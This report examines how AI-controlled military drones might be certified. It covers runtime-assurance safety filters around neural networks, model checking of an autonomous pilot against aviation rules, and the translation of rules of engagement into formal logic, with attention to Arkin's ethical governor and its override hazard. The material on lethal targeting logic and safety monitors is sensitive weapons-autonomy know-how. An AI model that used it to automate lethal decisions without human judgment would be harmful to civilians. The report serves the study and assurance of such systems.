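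ED-324 is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025, and a presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee does not expect to finish a separate gap analysis for reinforcement learning until June 2027. The first edition might cover the convoy drone's vision network, which learned from labelled images. The drone's steering network learned by trial and error, so its developers will probably have to wait longer for guidance.

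Even a finished standard would not bind the drone's makers. The European Union's basic aviation regulation of 2018 does not apply to aircraft carrying out military activities under a member state's control. International civil aviation law also excludes military aircraft, and each state is responsible for the airworthiness of its own. Armed forces nevertheless borrow from civil standards. The MAWA Forum lists DO-178 among the sources for its software criteria, and the US Air Force accepts civil certification for the unmodified parts of aircraft it buys from airliner manufacturers. A military authority can likewise adopt all or part of ED-324.

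The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI of every kind, from logistics software to weapons. It turns five ethical principles, including human-centricity and reliability, into instructions for project teams, with "must" marking compulsory steps and "should" marking good practice. The ministry calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. A team that cannot comply has to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than on what the job is. The policy therefore sets no limits in metres or seconds. The second part, which contains the guidance, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from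 a research project with the ministry's laboratory, Dstl.

A notice from the Military Aviation Authority makes the reliability principle more testable. Developers must set performance targets for each AI component in its operating context, then show that the component meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The Authority recommends that early projects freeze a model after training and use it only within defined conditions, with safety monitors built by traditional methods to limit the behaviour of the whole system. But the notice contains no targets. The applicant proposes an approach, and the regulator agrees to it case by case.

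ASTM F3269, ASTM International's practice for keeping aircraft within safe bounds, describes how to build in such monitors. A manufacturer may fly a "complex function", such as a neural network, without fully verifying it, provided that runtime-assurance components take over near a bound and bring the aircraft back. Those components need conventional assurance, so the tracing problem moves from the complex function to code that engineers can trace line by line. The manufacturer must supply the bounds, because the practice covers only how to enforce them.

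### A neural network behind a safety filter

Rowanhill and colleagues, who worked at two software firms and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, examined whether an aircraft built on this principle could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C. In their design, a neural network proposes each command. A safety filter, which is a form of runtime assurance, passes safe commands on unchanged and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Two other components set the operating mode and record data. The design was abstract and not based on a particular aircraft.

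The team reviewed the criteria in sections 14 and 15 that concern autonomous control, and kept the handbook's own method of compliance wherever it was practicable. They found it impracticable for only two criteria: 14.3.3, on software that causes hazardous events, and 15.2.3, which requires a plan to verify every function of the processing system. In both cases, the reason was that nobody can check a complex network's commands in every situation.

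For these two they built an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The handbook's unwritten reasoning has roughly this form:

C and V, therefore S

Here C is the set of properties that engineers verify in the controller, V is the set they verify in the vehicle, and S is the safety of the aircraft. With a neural network, C is out of reach. The filter allows a different argument:

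C′ and F and V′, therefore S

C′ and V′ are simpler sets of properties, and F is what engineers verify in the filter. The argument for F runs in four steps:

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter outputs only commands that keep the aircraft within its safety constraints.
3. It can do so because a fast and reliable algorithm exists, and the programmers have implemented it correctly.
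4. The algorithm works because engineers have built a correct barrier function for each constraint, and the filter can satisfy all of them at once.

A barrier function is a stricter version of a constraint that accounts for what the drone can still do. Suppose the drone must stay 30 metres from a parked truck and flies straight at it at 20 metres per second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, so the barrier function must require a distance of 70 metres at that speed. At 60 metres the drone still obeys the constraint but can no longer stop in time. If the drone meets the barrier function's requirement now, the filter can always find a command that keeps it met at the next step, and at every step after that while the filter stays in control.

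In these arguments, "therefore" means that the evidence supports the conclusion well but does not make it certain. The team also kept ordinary simulations of typical flights and edge cases as direct evidence, but accepted that these could not establish the claim alone. The complete argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Proofs and other mathematical analysis form the largest group, followed by analysis of requirements and simulation inputs.

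Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation for criterion 15.2.3, but the argument satisfies criterion 14.3.3 only in part, because it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. A filter that keeps the convoy drone away from the trucks and inside its three-kilometre zone provides no evidence about whom the drone shoots. Engineers could add some weapon rules to the filter. A simple filter can check the rule that the drone may not launch without a confirmation less than two seconds old, because the rule depends on a clock and a message. "Do not attack civilians" is harder, because the filter would have to identify civilians. If it relies on the vision network for that, it will repeat the network's mistakes.

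The team did not have time to review other important parts of the handbook, including section 6 on flight control. They leave it to domain experts and regulators to vet any such argument, and they do not report that any authority has accepted theirs for a real aircraft. They make a good case that the handbook can accommodate a neural network, but they do not show that one would pass certification.

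### The evidence for a correct constraint

The most revealing part of the method is a list of what engineers must collect to show that a barrier function is correct. Four of its entries are enough to show the pattern:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | A written constraint, peer review and sign-off by an authority |
| The model of disturbances, such as wind, is sufficient | A table of limits, a review of standards and literature, and expert review |
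| The mathematics leading to the barrier function is correct | The derivation, with review by peers and domain experts |
| The filter copes with corner cases | An analysis of those cases, expert review and plots of how the aircraft responded |

Someone can find an error in the last three claims by calculating or running a simulation, but the constraint itself is backed only by a signed document that some colleagues have read. The method can confirm that a filter enforces a constraint, but the constraint has to come from somewhere else. If an engineer wrote 30 metres where 60 was needed, the derivation would still be valid and every plot would show the drone keeping to the 30-metre limit.

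Peer review and sign-off can help. A reviewer might notice that the distance rule allows the drone to hover directly above a truck, and an official who has to sign has a reason to find out where the number came from. Rowanhill and colleagues also use STPA, the hazard analysis technique behind the Have Leash study, to support the development of safety requirements. This gives reviewers a chain of losses, hazards and unsafe commands to compare the constraint against. But certification adds no independent source of knowledge at this point, only a person with the authority to accept the result.

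### Licensing a machine like a pilot

Authorities approve human pilots differently. They publish rules, test each pilot's knowledge of them, watch some flights and issue a licence, but they don't verify the pilot's brain. If a machine takes over the pilot's job, engineers could take its requirements from the same rules, which authorities have already approved.

Regulators have encouraged this approach. Webster, Cameron and colleagues report in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that British civil guidance required an unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as a manned one, to behave equivalently, and to be transparent to other airspace users. Similarly, the Military Aviation Authority says that where the existing performance target is acceptable, AI that replaces human decisions may have to do at least as well overall.

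Webster and colleagues wrote a program called the Executive to make a pilot's decisions in a simulated aircraft. It requests clearance to taxi, decides when to avoid other traffic and checks the fuel, while a conventional flight control system works the controls. They wrote it in Gwendolen, a programming language in which a program consists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the fuel level is 200 litres". Each plan specifies what to do when some event occurs and certain beliefs hold. A person can read the reason for each of the Executive's decisions because it contains no neural network.

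The team drew eight of its 23 formal properties from the Rules of the Air, Britain's traffic law for aircraft. The other fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that people expect of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it. The team checked the properties with Agent JPF, a model checker built on NASA software. A model checker follows every path that a program could take in a model of its surroundings and reports any path that breaks a property.

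One of the Rules of the Air applies when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide: "each shall alter its course to the right". The property reads:

□ (B intruder → ◇ B avoiding)

B means "the Executive believes that". The formula means that whenever the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula omits the right turn and any deadline. Webster and colleagues consider the translation adequate because a separate route planner turns the aircraft to the right once that phase begins. They use the same formula for two more rules, including the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" against a collision, since the Executive has no other measure available.

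An airmanship property concerns fuel:

□ (order taxi route → B fuel level known)

The Executive may not order the aircraft to start taxiing unless it holds a belief about how much fuel is on board. An outdated reading would satisfy the formula, so the formula relies on a working fuel sensor. Other airmanship requirements were too obvious to appear in any syllabus for human pilots, such as that the commander should stop trying to complete a mission once it is done.

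The comparison with a pilot's licence has a weakness. An examiner who sees a candidate make a few good landings can assume a great deal about the rest of the candidate's flying, because people have ordinary common sense. Engineers cannot assume that a program has any, so they have to write down and check each piece of it. They also have to decide how to handle judgment. Webster and colleagues note that airmanship may sometimes require a pilot to break a written rule for safety, but none of their 23 formulas covers when to do so.

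### What the model checker found

The first version of the Executive violated some of the properties. In one case, the checker found in less than six minutes that the program could keep an old fuel reading in memory. The program received fuel updates at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two. With two readings in memory, it might have approved a route based on fuel the aircraft no longer had. Simulated test flights had missed the fault because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. After the team corrected one plan, the checker took almost two hours to explore the program again and found no violation.

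This is strong evidence for checking a program against written rules in addition to flying it. But the result applies only to the Executive's decisions, and the team assumed that the sensors, route planner and flight controls worked correctly. In the convoy drone, Agent JPF could check a readable program that decides when to ask the commander for help, but not the vision and steering networks.

One rule prohibits flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, but the original model included only sensor alerts, not distances. The team therefore built a second model with positions, speeds and headings, in which one intruder approached the aircraft head-on at the same height. The checker confirmed that the two stayed at least 500 feet apart for each sensor range tested, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps.

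They then compared the model with a more detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the model's aircraft changed heading instantly while the simulator's turned at 0.83 degrees per second. With that turn rate added, the model gave 929 feet, 109 more than the simulator. Both figures satisfy the rule, but overestimating the distance is the dangerous kind of error. If the rule had required 900 feet, the corrected model would have passed at that sensor range while the simulated aircraft broke the rule. No real aircraft flew in the study, so the difference between the simulator and a real aircraft is unknown.

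Webster and colleagues point out that a more realistic model can miss cases that a simpler one covers. In the simple model, a sensor reports either an intruder or no intruder, and the checker tries both. In a detailed model, the simulated traffic may never produce a head-on approach, so the checker never examines how the program would respond to one. They suggest using several models with different levels of detail. The checker itself would also need formal approval as a tool before a regulator could accept its results.

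A 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool translated around sixty of the Rules of the Air into temporal logic. Some rules are too vague to check as written. For example, an aircraft must clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible", which requires a definition of "possible". The Rules of the Air also don't cover when to fire a missile. Someone who flies an armed drone by remote control needs a qualification to fly it, but follows the rules of engagement on when to fire.

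## What rules of engagement say, and which parts a machine can test

Rules of engagement govern when the convoy drone may launch a missile and affect how testers would judge the launch afterwards. Under the Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, whether collateral damage is unacceptable depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The same strike could therefore count as an unintended engagement on one mission but not on another.

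Armed forces keep most of their operational rules secret, but two public texts show how drafters put them together. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers sample rules that any country can choose from and adapt. The other is the 2005 US standing rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with the classified parts removed. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US Army lawyers, lists the standing rules as current and describes them as a common template for mission-specific rules.

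### Law, policy and the needs of the mission

Rules of engagement can never authorise an attack that the law of armed conflict forbids. Governments restrict them further for political reasons, for example by allowing less harm to civilians than the law does. Commanders ask for the permissions they need to carry out their missions.

For the convoy, the law forbids attacking farmers. The government might add that no missile may land within 200 metres of a house, to keep the villagers' support. The commander might ask for permission to fire on vehicles that ignore a warning, because a car bomb went off on the same road last month. These rules look alike on the finished list, even though a senior enough authority can relax the 200-metre rule but not the ban on attacking farmers. Traceability therefore also has to cover the kind of source each rule comes from, or a later update may loosen a formula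 that should have stayed fixed.

The list may not be complete either. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* notes that further limits can appear in a United Nations Security Council resolution or in the order that starts the operation. The rules also have different status in different countries, with some treating them as lawful commands and others as guidance.

### When the rules don't mention an action

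Cole and colleagues draft restrictively. Commanders who find no rule about an action must assume that they have no authority for it, except in self-defence. The US standing rules are permissive: commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. A programmer would have to write these two defaults differently:

Restrictive: □ (the drone does *a* → a rule permits *a*)

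Permissive: □ (the drone does *a* → *a* is lawful and no rule forbids *a*)

The restrictive default is much easier to automate. Suppose the list doesn't mention firing at parked vehicles. Under the restrictive default, the drone doesn't fire at them, but under the permissive one it may fire if the strike is lawful, so the program needs a way to apply the whole law of armed conflict.

Air-defence units make a similar choice using a short code called weapons-control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Software can store the status as a single setting, but "free" and "tight" differ in whether crews may fire at someone they have not identified, which on a farm road includes nearly everyone.

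Under the US rules on self-defence, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Troops need not wait for either before attacking a force that the proper authority has declared hostile. The drone would therefore need one test for whether a target belongs to a declared hostile force and another for whether it is committing a hostile act or demonstrating hostile intent.

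### Who may change the rules

The US Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders adapt them to a mission with numbered supplemental measures. Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval. The next hundred need the approval of a combatant commander, who heads one of the largest US commands. More junior commanders can use most of the rest unless a superior withholds them. Commanders at every level may tighten the rules the Secretary has approved, but they must report it.

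In the Sanremo system, a commander sends a request and a superior authorises or refuses it. A superior can also retain a rule, which then has no effect until they activate it for one case, area or period. Officers seek this approval by the quickest suitable means and confirm it formally afterwards.

Cole and colleagues illustrate the exchange with an imaginary naval blockade. The commander asks for two new rules, one allowing force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission and one allowing ships to enter a neighbouring country's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. The superior grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy.

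Each message repeats every rule in force, so recipients need to keep only the latest one. This would also suit software, which could replace its whole table of rules at once. But the opening paragraph of the sample reply mistakenly authorises rule 20C, which was already in force, while the list of new rules correctly gives 20D. An officer would probably notice the mismatch and ask about it, but a program that read only the opening paragraph would load the wrong rule.

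### Sorting the rules by what a sensor can settle

The rules for the convoy escort range from distances that the drone can measure to judgments that no instrument can make:

| Rule | Convoy example | What the drone would measure or check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | No launch at a target over 800 metres from the road | Its own position, the range and bearing to the target, the time | The size of the measurement error |
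| Weapon and target lists | No missile at the village clinic | The target's position against a map | Whether the map is up to date |
| Required approval | No launch near houses unless the battalion commander agrees | A message from the right sender, and its age | Whether the approval covers this target |
| Identification | Launch only at people identified as armed by two means | Daylight and infrared images | How often both are wrong together |
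| Hostile intent | Launch at an approaching pickup only if it is about to attack | Distance, speed, heading, reaction to warnings | What the driver means to do |
| Necessity | Launch only if nothing gentler would stop the attack | Warnings already given, time left | Whether one more warning would have worked |
| Proportionality | No launch if harm to civilians would be excessive | People near the target, the reach of the blast | What stopping the attack is worth |

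A machine can test the first three rows with little more than a clock, a map and a record of messages. Identification is harder to test. One Sanremo rule requires visual identification plus a chosen number of other means, such as thermal imaging or an electronic reply from the target. Software can count the means. But the handbook's definition of "visual" includes binoculars and periscopes, and the rule lists electro-optical sensors separately, so "visual" probably means seen by a human eye. If so, a drone that carries only cameras can't satisfy this rule alone, however good its network is.

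The sample rules don't set a required probability. Suppose the commander adds one by ordering that the drone treat people as armed only when its network gives a confidence score of at least 95 per cent. In trials at that setting, the network correctly flags 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unarmed people. If the drone then sees five attackers and 995 unarmed people in a day, it will flag about five attackers and twenty unarmed people, so about four in five of the people it flags will be unarmed. The commander has to specify whether "95 per cent" refers to the network's score, the share of attackers it catches or the share of flagged people who are armed. That last share also depends on what proportion of the people on the road are armed.

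A second check with the same error rate would cut the twenty to fewer than one, but only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If both cameras feed the same network, and that network mistakes a shovel for a rifle in both daylight and infrared images, the second check adds almost nothing, even though the system satisfies a rule that only counts sensors.

According to the handbook by Cole and colleagues, hostile intent requires both a capability to attack and an intention to do so. The drone's cameras may show the capability, such as a machine gun on the back of a truck, but the drone can infer intention only from outward signs. The handbook's examples of these signs include aiming a weapon, moving into firing range and failing to respond to a warning.

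Force in self-defence is necessary only if gentler measures have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. The handbook lists six options, from presence through warnings and physical pressure to firearms. The drone can use only presence and firearms, so it would also need information about what the soldiers on the ground had already tried.

Proportionality has two meanings, and both texts warn against confusing them. In self-defence, it means using no more force than the threat requires. In a planned attack, it means weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which a legal review leaves to the commander. Cole and colleagues include this second test in a targeting checklist that resembles a program, with ten yes-or-no questions leading to "attack permitted" or "do not attack". Software could look up the answers to three of them: whether the rules authorise the attack, whether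 the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, and whether orders permit collateral damage. The tenth question is whether the civilian harm would be excessive, which is no easier to compute when it is part of a checklist.

A commander can avoid that question by ordering something stricter, such as no attack in which any collateral damage is foreseeable. For the drone, this might become:

□ (launch → no other person within 60 metres of the target)

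Policy has replaced a legal judgment with a measurement, but this also rules out some lawful attacks. These stricter standards generally do not apply in self-defence, when the convoy would most need the drone.

### The argument against complete formalisation

The two texts supply most of the premises for an argument that no formula can capture the rules completely:

1. A formal property must give a definite answer in every situation, using quantities that its authors chose in advance.
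2. Some terms in the rules have an open meaning. Both texts give examples of hostile intent, and both deny that any list of actions can settle it.
3. The meaning of an observation depends on context. The US rules tell aircrews to consider that an approaching aircraft may be in distress or its crew lost.
4. Some terms call for a value judgment. "Excessive" compares civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit.
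5. The drafters intend commanders to use discretion. According to the Department of Defense, the rules "can never substitute for their sound judgment".
6. So no formal property can mean the same as the complete rules.

Neither set of drafters was writing about software or drew this conclusion. Human Rights Watch came closer in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which argued that a machine would lack the human understanding needed to read other people's intentions. Ford's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* cites that report as a call for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons.

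Open meaning and context are weaker obstacles than they seem, since a neural network can weigh hundreds of cues that nobody has listed. But its definition of hostile intent would be implicit in its training data, like the convoy drone's definition of "armed person". Value judgments are not a complete barrier either, because someone can make them in advance, as the commander did with the 60-metre rule. The premise about discretion is the hardest to answer because better sensors don't affect it. If the drafters left a decision to the commander, replacing that decision with a formula changes the rule, even if the formula gives good results.

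### Formalising only the restrictions

People who want to automate part of the rules can accept this whole argument and reply that a useful formula need not mean the same as the rules. Engineers can formalise the restrictions, make the drone hold fire by default, and leave the rest to a person. The roboticist Ronald Arkin built the idea of withholding fire into a prototype called the ethical governor. In symbols:

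□ (launch → F and H)

F stands for the formal restrictions, and H means that a person has judged everything else. A launch that violates F breaks the rules, but one that satisfies F may still break them, so the formula also needs H.

Some earlier weapons had F without H. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes how the United States confined weapons that searched for their own targets. Each would attack only the target types in its approved library, and designers limited the area and duration of its search. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, and it ignored ships on the surface. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so a few formal restrictions were almost enough to prevent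 attacks on the wrong targets.

Surroundings are less helpful on land. The American weapon LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link to an operator could have supplied H, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

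This history fits the view of Ford, a US Army lawyer, that existing law is sufficient for most types of autonomous weapon and that compliance depends on the system and how people use it. GCSP's *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using rules of engagement to regulate military AI. Not all of these rules would have to be written into code. For example, a rule that forbids officers to switch on the drone's autonomous mode near a town binds the officers, so it doesn't have to be programmed into the drone.

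### A pickup that doesn't slow down

Suppose the convoy has stopped to change a tyre. The commander has authorised force and adopted a Sanremo rule that permits deadly force against vehicles that "have entered" a zone "and failed to depart when warned". The zone extends 300 metres from the trucks. A pickup enters the zone at 20 metres per second, heading straight for the trucks, and soldiers immediately fire a warning flare.

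To protect the soldiers from a car bomb, the missile has to hit the pickup at least 100 metres from them. The pickup covers 80 metres in the four seconds the missile takes to arrive, so the drone must launch by the time the pickup is 180 metres away, six seconds after the flare. A driver who sees the flare may need two seconds to react, which leaves about four seconds when continuing at full speed is useful evidence of the driver's intent.

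The formal restrictions don't help in those four seconds, because the pickup is inside the zone, the soldiers have warned the driver and the commander's authorisation is in force. Three of the handbook's signs of hostile intent may also be present: the pickup is closing on the trucks, its approach looks like an attack and the driver hasn't responded to the flare. All of this would also be true of a parent rushing an injured child to the clinic. The critics are right that no formula based on distance, speed and heading can distinguish that parent from an attacker, because the measurements would be the same.

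The wording of the rule causes another problem. A programmer might translate it as:

□ (launch at x → x is in the zone and warned and has not departed)

A driver who brakes hard after two seconds stops about 220 metres from the trucks. The pickup is inside the zone, so the formula still allows the launch, even though a soldier would see that the driver had obeyed.

Sending the decision to the commander is a limited safeguard, because the commander has only four seconds and the same video. They may, however, have a report that attackers have stolen a white pickup, or know that the clinic is just beyond the convoy. People also misidentify targets. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that human operators made most of those errors. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*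 shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, which CNAS attributes to overloaded commanders.

If the commander doesn't answer in time, the machine follows its default. Holding fire spares the family but exposes the soldiers to the bomber, whom a US commander has an obligation to stop. Choosing the default is a value judgment, and somebody with authority has to make it before the mission.

The time available is probably the most useful thing to formalise here. If soldiers fire the flare when the pickup is 600 metres away, the drone and the commander have 21 seconds before it is too late to launch. Engineers could require the drone to alert the commander whenever a vehicle within a kilometre turns towards the convoy, and testers could measure how quickly it does so. But more farmers would see flares, and the commander would get more false alarms.

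### Secret rules, allied rules and new rules

Engineers may not be allowed to see the rules they are supposed to formalise. Rules for real operations usually have the same classification as the operation's plan. In the US system, a supplemental measure's number and meaning are each unclassified, but together they are at least confidential. A traceability record that links a formula to the numbered measure behind it contains both, so it would be at least confidential too. Researchers without clearance have to work from public samples, and methods that work on those may not work on the real rules.

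In a coalition, the rules can also differ by country. Cole and colleagues include a sample chart for four countries enforcing a blockade together. One allows its ships to fire warning shots freely, and another forbids them. Only two allow disabling fire, and one of those requires permission from a higher authority. Gaston (2017) found that in Afghanistan, policy or tactical restrictions often ruled out the use of rules based on hostile acts and intent, and that many European soldiers were more cautious because they feared prosecution at home.

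The same problem could arise with the convoy. Suppose three of the twelve trucks belong to an ally. Under the US standing rules, self-defence covers other US forces nearby, but only the President or the Secretary of Defense can extend it to allied troops. Without that decision or a mission rule that allows the shot, the drone could defend only the other nine trucks. Its software would need data on each truck's nationality as well as its position.

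Rules also change faster than engineers can test new software. A message can add or cancel a rule during a mission, while the Pentagon's directive requires further tests after changes to a weapon. One solution is to build a fixed menu of rules into the software, with blanks for distances, areas and times that the commander fills in. The Sanremo rules already have this form, with "SPECIFY" marking each blank. Engineers would have to check every combination of rules and values that a commander might choose. Twenty rules that can each be on or off make over a million combinations, not counting the values in the blanks.

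A menu also can't contain every rule a mission will need. The Sanremo handbook leaves some numbers blank for unforeseen rules. In its imaginary blockade, the first request uses one of these, 50F, for a rule about entering the neighbour's territorial sea. A naval staff can write such a rule in a sentence, but the drone couldn't follow it until engineers had added it to the software and tested it.

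## Systems that turn rules of engagement into code

Engineers and researchers have tried for decades to write rules of engagement into software. Crews of some US Navy warships enter firing rules into a computer before a fight. Most other designs exist only in simulation or on paper.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor around 2009, with funding from the US Army. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it can block or change the attack. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast.

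The system checks each proposal against a stored list of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and includes a logical condition, a plain-language explanation, the origin of the rule and an on/off switch. Prohibitions from the law of armed conflict stay on the list for every mission, while the rules of engagement change with each one.

The two types of entry come from deontic logic, the logic of what is forbidden, permitted and obligatory. In most versions of that logic, an action is permitted if it is not forbidden. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, consider this too weak a condition for killing. They argue that a robot should use lethal force only when its orders oblige it to. The prototype used ordinary "and", "or" and "not", with the label "prohibition" or "obligation" stored beside each condition.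 Its decision rule was:

launch → D and not (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and C

D means the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. The Ps are the conditions of the active prohibitions, the Os are those of the obligations, and C means the expected collateral damage is acceptable. The governor blocks the attack if any P is true and permits it only if at least one O is true.

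Real rules of engagement mostly permit actions rather than require them. The Sanremo rule that the convoy's commander adopted permits deadly force against a vehicle that ignores a warning, but a soldier may still choose not to fire. Before the governor could fire under this rule, somebody would have to rewrite it as "vehicles that ignore a warning must be engaged", which would remove the discretion the drafters intended.

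Arkin's group tested the governor with a simulated drone whose other software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, based on a news report from 2006, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the zone where the drone could fire, but the list contained a prohibition with this condition:

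target identified and target near a cultural landmark

Both parts were true, so the governor blocked the attack and the drone went on with its mission.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out every attack, and the program was obliged to engage enemy convoys, so the decision depended on the expected collateral damage. The group had rated the importance of targets from 1 to 5 and set the collateral damage allowed at each level: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The convoy was rated 2. The program chose its most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and searched for the drop point that would do the least harm. It found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

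The program tries the strongest weapon first and turns to a less effective one only if the strongest would do too much harm. In the simulation, the drone carried Hellfire missiles as well as the bomb. The bomb had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the convoy but could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire could harm civilians only within 20 feet, but its chance of stopping the convoy was 20 per cent. The group made up these numbers for the demonstration, but the order of the search would matter with real ones too. When the programmers decided which weapon to try first, they made a value judgment about whether the bomb's better chance of stopping the convoy justifies the risk to the taxi.

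The design assumes that the drone can identify targets accurately. If the convoy drone's vision network labels a farmer with a shovel as a fighter, the governor starts from a false D and has no way to correct it. Gaps in the map are just as dangerous. If nobody has marked the cemetery, the program does not detect that the target is near it, so the prohibition does not apply.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback, so it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would use the design. More recent work, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to score weapons instead of restraining them. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a scale on which 0 means a use of the weapon would be illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines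 it, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. They plan to simulate many variations of scenarios such as the one with the hospital and the taxi, but they report no scores yet.

### Making an operator accept the rules

The governor has a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which makes a person accept responsibility for the rules before launch. Authorisation takes five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the program checks them.
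2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The program shows each obligation to use force, and the operator ticks a box to accept it. Related cases from the news follow.
4. The operator does the same for every prohibition that has changed since their training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

During the mission, an operator who thinks the drone is about to make a mistake can immediately withdraw its permission to fire. Making it fire against the governor's decision takes two people, ideally the operator and their superior. The program then reports what they did to military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits fire.

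Their formula for overrides contains a hazard of the kind that analysts look for in STPA. It uses "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

fire permitted = (governor permits) exclusive-or (operator overrides)

If the governor permits an attack on a pickup, the operator can use the override to stop the shot. But if the pickup passes a clinic a second later and the governor withdraws permission while the override is still on, the formula permits fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software detected that the override had changed from a command to stop into a command to shoot. Separate inputs for "stop" and "fire anyway" would remove the problem.

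Arkin and colleagues report one test of the advisor, in which an experimenter played an untrained user. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two scenarios, the cemetery and one in which a helicopter pilot is ordered to kill a wounded man. The test shows that the program can retrieve and display the rules, but not whether an operator understands them after ticking twenty boxes. Experiments were still under way to test whether the advice makes operators more likely to obey the law.

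### Mission orders that a program can check before launch

The governor checks each attack as it comes up. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, led by Don Brutzman, instead checks the whole mission beforehand. They write a mission as a series of goals. Each goal can end in success, permanent failure, or the vehicle recognising that continuing would break a constraint, and the orders specify what the vehicle does next in each case. In the simplest of their naval missions, the rescue of a sailor who has fallen overboard, a drone launches, meets the sailor, tracks them until they are safe, and returns. Examples of constraints include no-fly zones, time limits and actions that need permission first (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*).

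A translator turns these orders into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes (such as vehicles, goals and constraints) and the relationships between them. The relationship "canExecute" links a vehicle to the goals it can complete, and "canIdentify" links it to the constraints whose violation it can detect in advance. A reasoner, a program that works out the logical consequences of such statements, can then check the orders. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) says the reasoner can confirm that the vehicles can achieve the goals, that no possible course of the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least some courses might succeed.

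These strong claims depend on what the planners have declared. If an engineer enters that the convoy drone "canIdentify" an imminent attack on civilians, that part of the proof succeeds regardless of what the drone's cameras can detect. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint. The ontology doesn't contain the conditions that signal a violation or determine whether a goal has succeeded, so developers have to describe them separately in text and diagrams.

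The ontology language, OWL, can also let planning mistakes go unnoticed because it treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. Suppose the ontology states that every constraint has a vehicle that can identify it, and a planner forgets to assign one. Instead of reporting an error, the reasoner may infer that an unmentioned vehicle can identify the constraint. OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a goal may have only one successor and the orders mistakenly list two, the reasoner can conclude that the two are the same goal. The group has been exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

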